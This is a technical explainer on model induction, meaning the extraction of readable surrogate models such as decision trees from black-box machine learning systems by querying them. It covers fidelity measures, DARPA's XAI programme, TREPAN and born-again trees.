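# Model induction: extracting explainable models from black-box machine learning systems

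## What model induction is

Model induction is a way of explaining a trained machine learning system without examining its internals. An investigator submits inputs to the system, records the outputs, and fits a second model to those records. This second model, usually called a surrogate, is simple enough for a person to read, such as a decision tree, a short list of rules, a weighted sum, or sometimes a small program. The system under study is called a black box because the investigator works with it only through inputs and outputs, though its owner may know how it works inside.

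Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model it bought from a vendor. The model takes forty facts about an applicant and returns a number between 0 and 1, and the bank lends when the number is 0.6 or higher. Nobody at the bank can see why one applicant gets 0.71 and another 0.48. So an analyst runs 5,000 past applications through the model, records whether each scores at least 0.6, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree predicts refusal for anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. It predicts approval for everyone else, except those who missed a payment in the past year and have held their current job for less than five years.

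The tree and the model reach the same decision on 920 of 1,000 further applications. This agreement rate, 92%, is the tree's fidelity. Accuracy, by contrast, is how often a model's decisions turn out to be right. If the vendor's model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers who carry a lot of debt, a tree with high fidelity should make the same mistake, because the tree is meant to show what the model does.

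Explaining credit decisions is a standard motive for this kind of work. In *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, Burkart and Huber (2020) list a lender's legal obligation to explain a refusal among the reasons for wanting explanations. They don't think every system needs one. Aircraft collision avoidance has run for years without explanations, which they consider acceptable because engineers can describe the task precisely and check whether the system does it.

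Some models are easier to read than others. A decision tree sorts an input by a chain of tests on its features and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so each weight shows how much its feature affects the output. A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the outputs of the units below it. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explained that people find these networks hard to follow because the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, and because a concept that means something to a person is often spread across many units. A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a random resampling of the data, and takes their vote. Each tree may be readable even though the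 whole forest isn't, which suggests that readability depends a lot on size.

### The task stated formally

Write $f$ for the black box, $G$ for a class of readable models and $D$ for the query distribution, the probability distribution from which the investigator draws inputs. Let $L(g(x), f(x))$ be the cost of a disagreement on input $x$. For decisions, $L$ can be 0 when the two models agree and 1 when they differ; for scores, it can be the squared difference. Let $\Omega(g)$ count the parts of the surrogate: its nodes, rules or terms. The task is then to find

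$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(g(x), f(x))\big] + \lambda\,\Omega(g).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement the investigator will accept to drop one part. With $\lambda = 0.01$, adding the disagreement and the size penalty gives the bank's three-test tree a total of 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. A tree with 20 tests that disagrees with the model on only 3% of applications has a total of 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23, so the small tree is better. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the totals are 0.083 and 0.050, and the big tree is better. The data don't determine $\lambda$, which reflects how much complexity the reader is willing to work through.

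In practice nobody can compute the expectation, because the investigator knows $f$ only at the points queried. The remedy is to draw inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ from $D$, query each one, and minimise the average disagreement over the sample. Burkart and Huber write the task in this form under the name "surrogate model fitting". They have no penalty term and build simplicity into the class $G$ instead, for instance by allowing only trees of depth 3. (They also call the error measure a fidelity score, which is a little confusing, since a lower value means higher fidelity.)

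The surrogate depends on the choice of $D$. If the analyst had drawn each of the forty facts independently at random, her queries would have included 19-year-olds with thirty years in the same job, and the tree would have used some of its few tests on these impossible applicants. Two analysts with the same black box and the same class of trees can get different surrogates, without either making a mistake, because they asked about different applicants.

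Global and local surrogates also differ in $D$. A global surrogate should match the black box over the whole input distribution, for which Burkart and Huber use the training inputs or another representative sample. A local surrogate should match it only near one chosen input, such as a single refused applicant. The best-known local method is LIME, which typically fits a weighted sum around the chosen input. A local surrogate that is right about one applicant can be quite wrong about the next, which is a problem only if someone reads it as a description of the whole model.

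### DARPA's three strategies

The name goes back to a funding call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). DARPA is the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The call began from a contrast with early AI, in which programs reasoned by logic over symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps. Machine learning gave better results and took the trace away. DARPA sketched three strategies for getting something like it back:

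- **Deep explanation** changes deep learning itself, so that a network learns features a person can name, or adds a second network that generates explanations of the first.
- **Interpretable models** are alternatives whose structure a person can read from the start, such as Bayesian rule lists, which are short chains of if-then rules that a statistical procedure learns from data.
- **Model induction** experiments with any given model, as a black box, "to infer an approximate, explainable model".

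DARPA gave LIME as its example of model induction, and it funded the strategy because a method that needs only inputs and outputs could apply to almost any machine learning application. In the same paragraph of the call, DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This falls outside the formal task above because a plausible story need not agree with the system on any input.

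*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides that the programme's manager showed to prospective bidders a day later, tentatively listed "model induction teams" as one of three groups of developers. The label fits the teams DARPA funded rather poorly. An update under the same title (Gunning, 2017) lists eleven funded teams, three of which are relevant here.

The Rutgers University team is the only one with "model induction" as its main label, and it did not fit a surrogate model. It used Bayesian teaching, which selects the training examples that best convey a model's inference to a person. For example, it can explain why a model classifies a face as angry by showing which training faces that face resembles and which it differs from.

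Charles River Analytics worked with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University on what DARPA called causal model induction. According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the team probed a system's internal representation for user-defined concepts, systematically included or removed those concepts, and built a causal model of their effect on the system's operation. The resulting model is readable, but the method looks inside the system, so Gunning's update uses the term "grey box".

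Texas A&M University worked with Washington State on "mimic learning", in which a deep model makes the predictions and a shallow one explains them. This is the closest of the three to DARPA's definition of model induction. Part of Carnegie Mellon's work on explainable reinforcement learning also came close, producing descriptions of black-box agents from logs of their behaviour.

Gunning seems to have had the plain version in mind. In *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article for the military communications association AFCEA, he described training a complex system alongside another that generates a decision tree to explain what the network is doing. He added that the result may not be the exact algorithm in the black box. This large concession separates fidelity, which concerns outputs, from mechanistic faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produces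 them. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021).

### Asking questions or reading weights

The practice is at least two decades older than DARPA's name for it. In the early 1990s, researchers who wanted to know what their neural networks had learned worked on "rule extraction". *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified the methods by five criteria, which *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists as the language of the rules, the method's "translucency", the quality of the rules, the computation required, and portability across architectures. Translucency is how much of the network's internals a method uses, and the field's lasting terms come from this criterion.

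Decompositional methods use the network's weights to derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine those rules. Pedagogical methods only query the network: a rule learner tries to learn the function the network computes, using the same input features. According to Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) introduced this idea in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, a year before the taxonomy named it. Model induction is the pedagogical approach applied to any black box. Eclectic methods, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), may analyse the network's internals but still give rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

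Craven's thesis contains a network small enough to treat both ways. It has five true-or-false inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a single output unit with a bias of −9. The output is 1 when the weights of the true inputs plus the bias total more than 0.

Three rules that describe the network completely can be worked out from its weights. The output is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false, because the total is then at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and neither $x_3$ nor $x_4$ can lower it. By the same arithmetic, the output is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true and $x_5$ is false, and when $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all true, whatever the value of $x_5$.

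Someone who can only query the model submits all 32 possible inputs. The model returns 1 for eight of them, and $x_1$ is true in all eight. Flipping $x_4$ never changes the output. A rule learner can recover the same three rules from this table of inputs and outputs without access to the model's weights.

With 30 such inputs the full table has more than a billion rows, so a pedagogical method has to sample. A rule that holds on every sampled input may still fail on an untested one, whereas some methods that use the weights can guarantee that a rule holds for every input it covers. Craven describes one such method, by Gallant, which passes ranges of activation through the network and accepts only rules that are certain to hold.

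Reading weights also has drawbacks, and Craven thought they were the more serious ones. Many of the methods he reviewed required a special architecture or training procedure. The unit-by-unit methods assumed that units behave like on-off switches, which trained units often don't, and their rule sets tended to grow with the network even when the function it computed was no more complicated. Searching for rules also took a lot of computation, because $n$ true-or-false features give $3^n$ candidate rules of the form "A and B and not C", or about 3.5 billion for 20 features. None of the methods he reviewed could handle an arbitrary classifier. His alternative was TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from queries. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) had presented it the year before.

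Craven uses "global" and "local" in a different sense in this older work, which can mislead readers. His local methods explain a network unit by unit, and his global methods relate its inputs directly to its outputs. Neither term refers to the neighbourhood of a chosen input.

### Neighbouring tasks

The analyst at the bank could have ignored the vendor's model and grown a tree on the bank's own records of who repaid. This would replace $f(x_i)$ in the formula with the true outcome $y_i$, and Burkart and Huber treat it as a separate problem. Unlike the surrogate, which describes the vendor's model, the resulting tree would describe borrowers. Its labels would also be limited to people the bank had lent money to, whereas the model can score anyone, including applicants the analyst makes up.

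If the tree grown on repayment records predicts about as well as the vendor's model, the bank should probably use the tree. The case for surrogates therefore relies on DARPA's premise of an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The evidence that this tension holds generally is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Gunning and Aha call their own graph of the trade-off "notional", and Burkart and Huber cite Cynthia Rudin's objection that the supposed advantage of complex models often disappears on structured data with meaningful features, such as loan applications. Surrogates are more clearly useful when the black box is already in use and the person asking about it cannot replace it.

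Distillation, in the broad sense, is training any model on the outputs of another, and model induction is the case in which the new model must be readable. Engineers mostly distil for speed. They train a small network to imitate a large one so that it needs less compute or fits on a phone, and they don't mind if the small network is as opaque as the large one. In the formula, $\Omega$ then measures the resources needed to run the model, and $G$ can contain any model that runs fast enough.

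Someone who copies a model to steal it drops the penalty altogether, because he wants a working substitute for a service somebody else paid to build and doesn't need to understand how it works. His queries may look exactly like the analyst's, so a vendor who limits the number of queries or rounds the scores to frustrate thieves will also leave honest investigators with worse surrogates.

### The three kinds of learning

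Textbooks divide machine learning by the information the learner receives. In supervised learning, it receives inputs paired with correct answers. In unsupervised learning, it receives only inputs and looks for structure, for example by sorting customers into clusters. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives rewards, and learns a policy, a function that maps each state to an action.

Fitting a surrogate is supervised learning in all three cases. The black box $f$ labels each input $x$, and the surrogate is fitted to the pairs $(x, f(x))$. The fitting procedure does not depend on how $f$ arrived at its answers. Craven used this in 1996 to apply TREPAN to networks for classification, exchange-rate prediction and elevator control. The elevator network had been trained by reinforcement learning. DARPA's programme covered classification and reinforcement learning but set no challenge in unsupervised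 learning.

The output to be matched and the source of realistic inputs depend on the type of system. A supervised predictor returns a label or a score, and past cases like the bank's old applications are usually available as inputs. A clustering returns a cluster number, but the investigator may not be able to query it on new points, because many clustering procedures assign only the points they were run on. The investigator must then either work from those existing assignments or add a rule, such as assigning each new point to the nearest cluster centre. If a rule is added, the surrogate will partly explain that rule as well as the original clustering.

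A policy returns an action, and its realistic inputs are the states it reaches by acting. An investigator can collect these states by running the policy. But when a surrogate chooses the actions instead, its mistakes can lead to states that the policy never visited, and the investigator has no record of the policy's actions there.

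## Measuring how closely a surrogate matches the black box

For models that return decisions, Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, wrote fidelity as one minus the probability of a mismatch:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[g(x) \neq f(x)\big].$$

Accuracy has the same form, with the true answer in place of $f(x)$, so measuring fidelity doesn't require true answers. The bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, but the analyst can compare her tree with the vendor's model on any application as soon as it arrives. She should use applications that weren't used to fit the tree, since a big enough tree can memorise its own sample. With 1,000 such applications, a measured fidelity of 92% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points.

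The vendor's model returns a score before the bank turns it into a decision, and a surrogate can try to match the score itself. Exact agreement is then too much to ask. One common measure is the mean absolute difference between the two scores. Another is R-squared, which compares the surrogate's squared errors with the spread of the black box's scores around their mean $\bar f$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\big)^2}.$$

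An R-squared of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every black-box score. An R-squared of 0 means that it does no better than always returning the black box's average score, and a negative value means that it does worse.

For example, if the vendor's model scores five applicants at 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and a surrogate scores them at 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.80, the mean absolute difference is 0.06. The squared differences add up to 0.025, and the squared deviations of the vendor's scores from their mean add up to 0.20, so R-squared is 1 − 0.025/0.20 = 0.875. At the bank's threshold of 0.6, the two models make the same decision on four of the five applicants. They differ on the third, whom the vendor's model scores at 0.60 and the surrogate at 0.55.

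Mean absolute difference and R-squared can give very different results for the same surrogate. If the black box scores five applicants at 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, a surrogate that always returns 0.60 has a mean absolute difference of 0.012 and an R-squared of 0. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) divides each difference by the larger of the two scores, so a gap between 0.01 and 0.02 counts as much as one between 0.40 and 0.80. R-squared also works for language models if the investigator picks a number for the surrogate to match. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) uses the distance between a model's responses to an original prompt and to an altered one.

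Investigators should report how closely a surrogate matches the model, whichever measure they use. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, advises always reporting an error measure with a surrogate tree, because there are few theoretical guarantees that the tree represents the model. A surrogate that matches the model poorly may still be useful. *φ-Table* (2025), which summarises models with linear surrogates, recommends treating the coefficients in that case as a more limited description of the model.

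### Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other

Let $a$ be the black box's accuracy, $f$ the surrogate's fidelity (a number here, not the function), and $p$ the share of inputs on which the black box is right and the surrogate agrees with it. Every input then falls into one of four cells:

| | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Black box right | $p$ | $a - p$ |
| Black box wrong | $f - p$ | $1 - a - f + p$ |

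When there are only two possible answers, a surrogate that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. Its accuracy $s$ is therefore the top-left cell plus the bottom-right one, or $1 - a - f + 2p$. Now $p$ cannot be larger than $a$ or $f$, and it cannot be smaller than $a + f - 1$, or the bottom-right cell would be negative. Substituting these limits gives

$$a + f - 1 \;\le\; s \;\le\; 1 - |a - f|.$$

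Both limits also hold with more than two classes, but the exact formula for $s$ doesn't, because two models can then give the same input different wrong labels.

Craven and Shavlik's neural network for heart disease had an accuracy of 84.5%, and the tree that TREPAN extracted from it had a fidelity of 94.1%. These figures imply that the tree's accuracy should lie between 78.6% and 90.4%, and the measured value was 81.8%. It follows that both models were right on $p$ = 80.2% of patients and both were wrong on 13.9%. The network was wrong on 15.5% of patients, so the tree repeated about nine in ten of its mistakes. The two disagreed on the other 5.9%, with the network right on 4.3% of all patients and the tree on 1.6%.

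A surrogate meant to explain a network should repeat the network's mistakes. Zhou pointed out that whenever a network gets an input wrong, its surrogate must either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. He called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and blamed it on researchers confusing two goals. Those who want a readable model to replace the network should judge it by accuracy and ignore fidelity, while those who want to understand the network should do the reverse. When the goal is understanding, a surrogate more accurate than its black box is a bad sign, and Bewley (2020) adds in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* that it may hide the black box's limitations.

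Zhou called accuracy useless for understanding a network, which seems too strong. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs. Its R-squared against the actual costs was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R-squared of 0.92, but its R-squared against the actual costs was only 0.67. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed included whatever made the network better than a linear model, which a reader could not have known from the 0.92 alone.

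These numbers are consistent. The surrogate's root-mean-square error against the truth is at most the network's error plus the root-mean-square difference between their predictions. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do, a surrogate with this fidelity could have scored as low as 0.59.

High accuracy doesn't prove high fidelity either. The two-class bounds also apply with fidelity and the surrogate's accuracy swapped, so two models that are each 90% accurate agree on between 80% and 100% of inputs. At 80% agreement, the surrogate shares none of the black box's mistakes. The bank's analyst could have a tree that accurately predicts the outcomes in the repayment records but doesn't show that the vendor's model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers with a lot of debt.

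### Rare answers and small groups

If a fraud detector flags 5% of payments, a surrogate that never flags any has a fidelity of 95% but gives no information about which payments the detector flags.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of cheap agreement. *Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026) uses it to compare an astronomical classifier with the true labels, and the formula is the same for comparing a surrogate with a black box:

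$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each model kept its overall rates of "yes" and "no" but their outputs were independent. For the surrogate that always outputs "no", $p_e$ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, which equals $p_o$, so kappa is 0.

If a surrogate flags 50 payments in 1,000, and 30 of them are among the 50 that the detector flags, the two models disagree on 40 payments. Fidelity is then 96%, one point higher than for a surrogate that flags nothing. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58, compared with 0 for the surrogate that flags nothing.

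It is often clearer to report fidelity separately for each of the black box's answers. The constant surrogate matches all of the "no" answers and none of the "yes" answers, while the better one matches 98% and 60%. Another quick check is output coverage, the share of possible answers that the surrogate can give at all (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying VXAI*). *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting surrogates, gives a reason besides rarity to break fidelity down, warning that overall agreement and R-squared may also be inadequate when some mistakes are more serious than others.

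A high average fidelity can also hide low fidelity for a group of people. For example, a surrogate that matches the black box on 96% of all inputs may match it on only 40% of inputs from a group that makes up 5% of the total, if it matches on 98.9% of the rest.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network and a linear classifier on each dataset, fitted local and global surrogates, and compared fidelity by sex or race. Their main measure is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-matched group. For the neural network that predicted bar exam results, this gap was 21.4 points with LIME, even though LIME's overall fidelity was above 85%. The gap was 11.5 points with a small decision tree and 13.5 with an additive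 model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. On the other three datasets, the gap for global surrogates never exceeded 1.5 points. Large gaps seem uncommon, but they can't be detected from overall fidelity alone.

The gap from the average can also understate the disparity between groups. On the income data, LIME's fidelity to the neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but fidelity for the worse-matched sex was only 6.9 points below average. Those figures imply that this sex made up about two-thirds of the data, so the average was close to its own fidelity. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore also report the mean difference between groups, and *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses both measures. Rebalancing the surrogate's training data across groups did not reliably reduce the gap, and in one case made it substantially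 larger.

Differences in a surrogate's errors between groups matter a lot when someone uses it to audit a model for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups' approval rates under the surrogate equals the gap under the black box plus the difference in the surrogate's average error between the groups. The result follows from writing each surrogate output as the black box's output plus an error, averaging within each group, and subtracting one group's average from the other's. For example, if equal numbers of men and women apply for loans, a lender's model might approve 70% of the men and 50% of the women. A surrogate that copies the model but wrongly approves a further 10% of all the women would approve 60% of them. Its fidelity would be 95%, but it would show a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

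### Every figure depends on the test inputs

The analyst's tree agreed with the vendor's model on 92% of past applications. If a fifth of those applications were borderline, the tree could have agreed on 97% of the clear-cut cases and only 72% of the borderline ones. In that case, a recession that doubled the share of borderline applicants to two-fifths would lower fidelity to 87%, even though neither model had changed.

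A fidelity figure means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it. Bewley treats "over what dataset" as the key question, and notes that an investigator may reasonably choose inputs relevant to a particular question about the black box. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for a network that predicts house prices had an R-squared of about 0.65 on middle-income homes, but 0.29 on the lowest-income tenth, which the training data had left out.

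A local surrogate's fidelity depends on which input it explains. Hall used LIME to explain a low, a median and a high score from the same model, and got R-squared values of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. For the median case, the model's score was 0.30 and the surrogate's was 0.47. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures local fidelity on 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set radius of the chosen input. This gives a precise average for the synthetic inputs, but real inputs may be concentrated in a small part of that region.

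### Coverage and complexity

Coverage is how much of the input space a surrogate applies to. For rules and trees, Dembinsky and colleagues define it as the share of inputs that at least one rule or path captures. A complete decision tree captures every input, so coverage matters mainly for incomplete rule sets and local surrogates.

The analyst could publish one rule from her tree and stop there: the model refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. Suppose this rule applies to a quarter of applicants and is right about the model for 99% of them. Her options, including the 20-test tree from earlier, are then:

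| Surrogate | Tests | Coverage | Fidelity where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rule | 1 | 25% | 99% |
| Small tree | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Large tree | 20 | 100% | 97% |

None of these beats another on every measure, so together they form a Pareto frontier. Which one to choose depends on the reader. The single rule has the best fidelity partly because it leaves out the harder applicants, on whom the small tree matches the model only about 90% of the time.

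The values in the complexity column also depend on what is counted. Craven and Shavlik counted both the nodes of a tree and the symbols in its tests, since one node can combine several conditions. For heart disease, TREPAN's tree is simpler than a conventional one by one count and more complex by the other.

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, studied the trade-off by treating coverage as the radius of a ball around a chosen input. They began with a global tree of depth 5 and seven leaves, which matched a black box on 92% of an even grid of points. They argued that on a smaller region, a tree of that size could do at least as well, or a simpler one could reach the same 92%.

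Fitting a surrogate to a small region often makes it match the black box more closely, but this is not guaranteed. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase, however small the region. Easy inputs far from the boundary also raise average fidelity across the whole space, and a small region may contain few of them, so fidelity there can be lower.

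The argument is stronger for linear surrogates, because a smooth curve looks straighter up close. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear classifiers to 2,000 points drawn from circles of various sizes around one input. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank, then levelled off. The weight on one feature was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones, so whether that feature appears to count for or against the input depends on the radius. They also fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on a fresh sample of 200 points, and the average weight still changed sign, so the change is unlikely to be a sampling accident.

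The surrogates' complexity also changed as expected. On a dataset of concentric circles, trees with no size limit got simpler as the region shrank. On diabetes data, smaller regions generally allowed linear surrogates with fewer non-zero weights and higher fidelity.

Some of this improvement is trivial, because a small enough ball lies entirely on one side of the boundary, where the black box always gives the same answer and a constant surrogate has perfect fidelity. Poyiadzi and colleagues guard against this in several experiments by reporting agreement separately for the two classes. The ball is also a crude way to define a region, since with the bank's forty features it would include many impossible applicants. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest stretching the ball by different amounts along different features to suit the user's needs.

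## Growing a decision tree by querying the black box

Standard programs for learning decision trees, such as CART and C4.5, work from the top down. At each node, the program tries every available test, keeps the one that best separates the answers, and sends each training example down the matching branch. Each split leaves fewer examples for the next one. If the bank's analyst starts with 5,000 past applications and every test divides them evenly, about 156 applications reach each node after five tests and about five after ten, which is too few to choose another test reliably.

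The analyst can get around this because her labels come from the vendor's model. She can make up 1,000 applicants with high debts and a recent missed payment, submit them to the model, and use its answers to choose the next test. The lowest node in the tree can then have as many examples as the root.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN around this advantage. The program first replaces the true labels of the network's training examples with the network's predictions. It then grows the tree node by node, and when too few training examples reach a node, it generates more and queries the network for their labels. In the 1995 experiments, the minimum was 1,000 examples per split, so TREPAN generated 960 examples for a node with 40 training examples.

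An invented input has to satisfy every test on the path from the root to the node. TREPAN draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, restricted to the values the path allows. For a feature with a few categories, the distribution is how often each category occurs. For a continuous feature, TREPAN puts a small bell curve on each observed value and adds the curves up. At a node that requires debts above 40% of income, it would draw a debt level from the part of the curve above 40%, then draw age, job and every other feature without regard to the debt level.

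Most tree learners test one feature per node. TREPAN uses m-of-n tests, which an input passes when at least m of n listed conditions hold. For example, a test might require at least two of three conditions: debts above 40% of income, a missed payment in the past year, and less than five years in the current job. An ordinary tree needs five nodes to express this test. TREPAN builds each test by starting with the single condition that most reduces uncertainty about the network's answer, then adding conditions as long as they reduce it further. Each addition either keeps m the same or raises it by one.

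These tests make sampling harder, since an input can satisfy them in several ways. Craven works through a node that requires $x_1 > 0.4$ and at least one of two alternatives, $x_1 < 0.6$ or "$x_2$ is true", where $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is true half the time. Given the first requirement, the alternatives have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one alternative to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and draws the remaining values without enforcing the other. Craven describes the result as the joint distribution of the features given the constraints. This isn't quite right, because both alternatives hold in 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 40% of the inputs TREPAN draws, when they should both hold in only 25%. TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two such tests on one path, because finding an input that satisfies several overlapping tests can be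 a hard search problem.

A node becomes a leaf when the network almost certainly gives nearly every input there the same answer. TREPAN keeps querying until there is a probability below $\delta$ that the most common answer covers less than a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the node's inputs. If all the answers so far agree, the number of examples needed is

$$m_L = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

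where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the settings of the 1995 experiments, $z$ is 1.645 and TREPAN needs 52 unanimous answers. (The formula, from Craven's thesis, is an approximation. An exact calculation asks for 59, the first power at which 0.95 falls below 0.05.)

At any moment several nodes may be waiting for a split. Conventional programs finish one branch before starting another, and the order makes no difference to them because they split everything they can. TREPAN has a size limit, so it splits the most promising node first, using the score

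$$\text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big).$$

Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at node $n$, and fidelity is the tree's current agreement with the network on those inputs. TREPAN scores the node by reach × (1 − fidelity). This is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that node, and therefore the most that splitting the node could add to the tree's overall fidelity. A node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9 scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and a node with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5 scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. TREPAN splits the second node before the first, even though four times as many inputs arrive at the first.

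This ordering seems to have little effect on fidelity. When Craven grew trees a whole level at a time instead, fidelity was about the same on all six classification problems in his thesis. The main benefit of the ordering is that the user can stop growing the tree at any size.

### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters and protein-coding regions in DNA, and predicting the party of US representatives from their votes. They allowed at most 15 tests per tree. For comparison, they ran C4.5 on the true labels, as someone with no network to query would do.

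| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| TREPAN tests | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| TREPAN conditions within those tests | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
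| C4.5 tests, one condition each | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, significantly so on all but promoters. Craven says in his thesis that he selected his test problems, including these four, because networks beat conventional trees on them, so the results don't show that extracting a tree from a network usually produces a better one. On a problem where C4.5 does as well as the network, the network has no advantage in accuracy to pass on to the extracted tree.

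The promoter tree is the least convincing explanation. Its accuracy was higher than its fidelity, and the two-class formula linking these measures implies that the tree and the network were both wrong on about 3.8% of the examples. The network was wrong on 9.4%, so the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes, compared with about 90% for heart disease. The tree would therefore be little help to someone who wanted to know where the promoter network goes wrong.

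In the thesis, Craven raised the minimum sample to 10,000 and the size limit to 31 tests, and changed some details of the algorithm. Fidelity rose on all four problems, to 89.1% on promoters and 96.0% on heart disease. The promoter trees still averaged only 11.7 tests, but those tests contained 105.5 feature conditions in total, up from 23.8. With about nine conditions per test, the trees are not easy to read even though they have few nodes.

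### Born-again trees and the cost of rejection

Leo Breiman, one of the creators of CART, and Nong Shang developed a similar idea, born-again trees, in 1996. Each is a single tree grown on inputs that a more accurate model has labelled. Vidal (2020) adapted the name to describe a search for one simpler classifier that faithfully reproduces an ensemble of trees.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) points out that born-again trees sample data inefficiently. They use rejection sampling, which draws inputs from the whole distribution and, at each node, keeps only those that satisfy the conditions on the path to it. If a fraction $r$ of inputs reach a node, it takes $1/r$ draws on average to get one usable input. After ten even splits, $r$ is 1/1,024, so 1,000 usable inputs take about a million draws.

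Rejecting draws wastes less in a perfectly balanced tree, because a draw that one node rejects is useful at another, and the same million inputs supply every node at that depth. In a lopsided tree, some nodes can use very few of the draws. If a path requires three unrelated diagnoses, each of which 2% of patients have, only 0.02³ of patients, or 8 in a million, reach its end, and finding 1,000 usable patients would take 125 million draws. With a fixed number of draws, the node gets almost no data, which is the problem that queries were supposed to solve.

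### Sampling inside a node exactly

Bastani and colleagues avoid rejection sampling by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the training inputs, because this distribution is easy to restrict. The mixture models the population as $K$ groups, where group $j$ has weight $\phi_j$. Within each group, each feature $i$ follows its own Gaussian distribution, independently of the other features.

Their trees use ordinary single-feature tests such as "debts ≤ 40% of income". However many tests there are on a path, together they only put a lower limit $s_i$ and an upper limit $t_i$ on each feature (either can be infinite). Let $p_{ji}$ be the chance that a value drawn from group $j$'s bell curve for feature $i$ falls within those limits. The group's weight among inputs at the node is then

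$$w_j = \frac{\phi_j \prod_i p_{ji}}{\sum_k \phi_k \prod_i p_{ki}}.$$

The algorithm picks a group at random, using these weights as probabilities. It then draws each feature from that group's bell curve, cut off at the limits so that every sampled point reaches the node.

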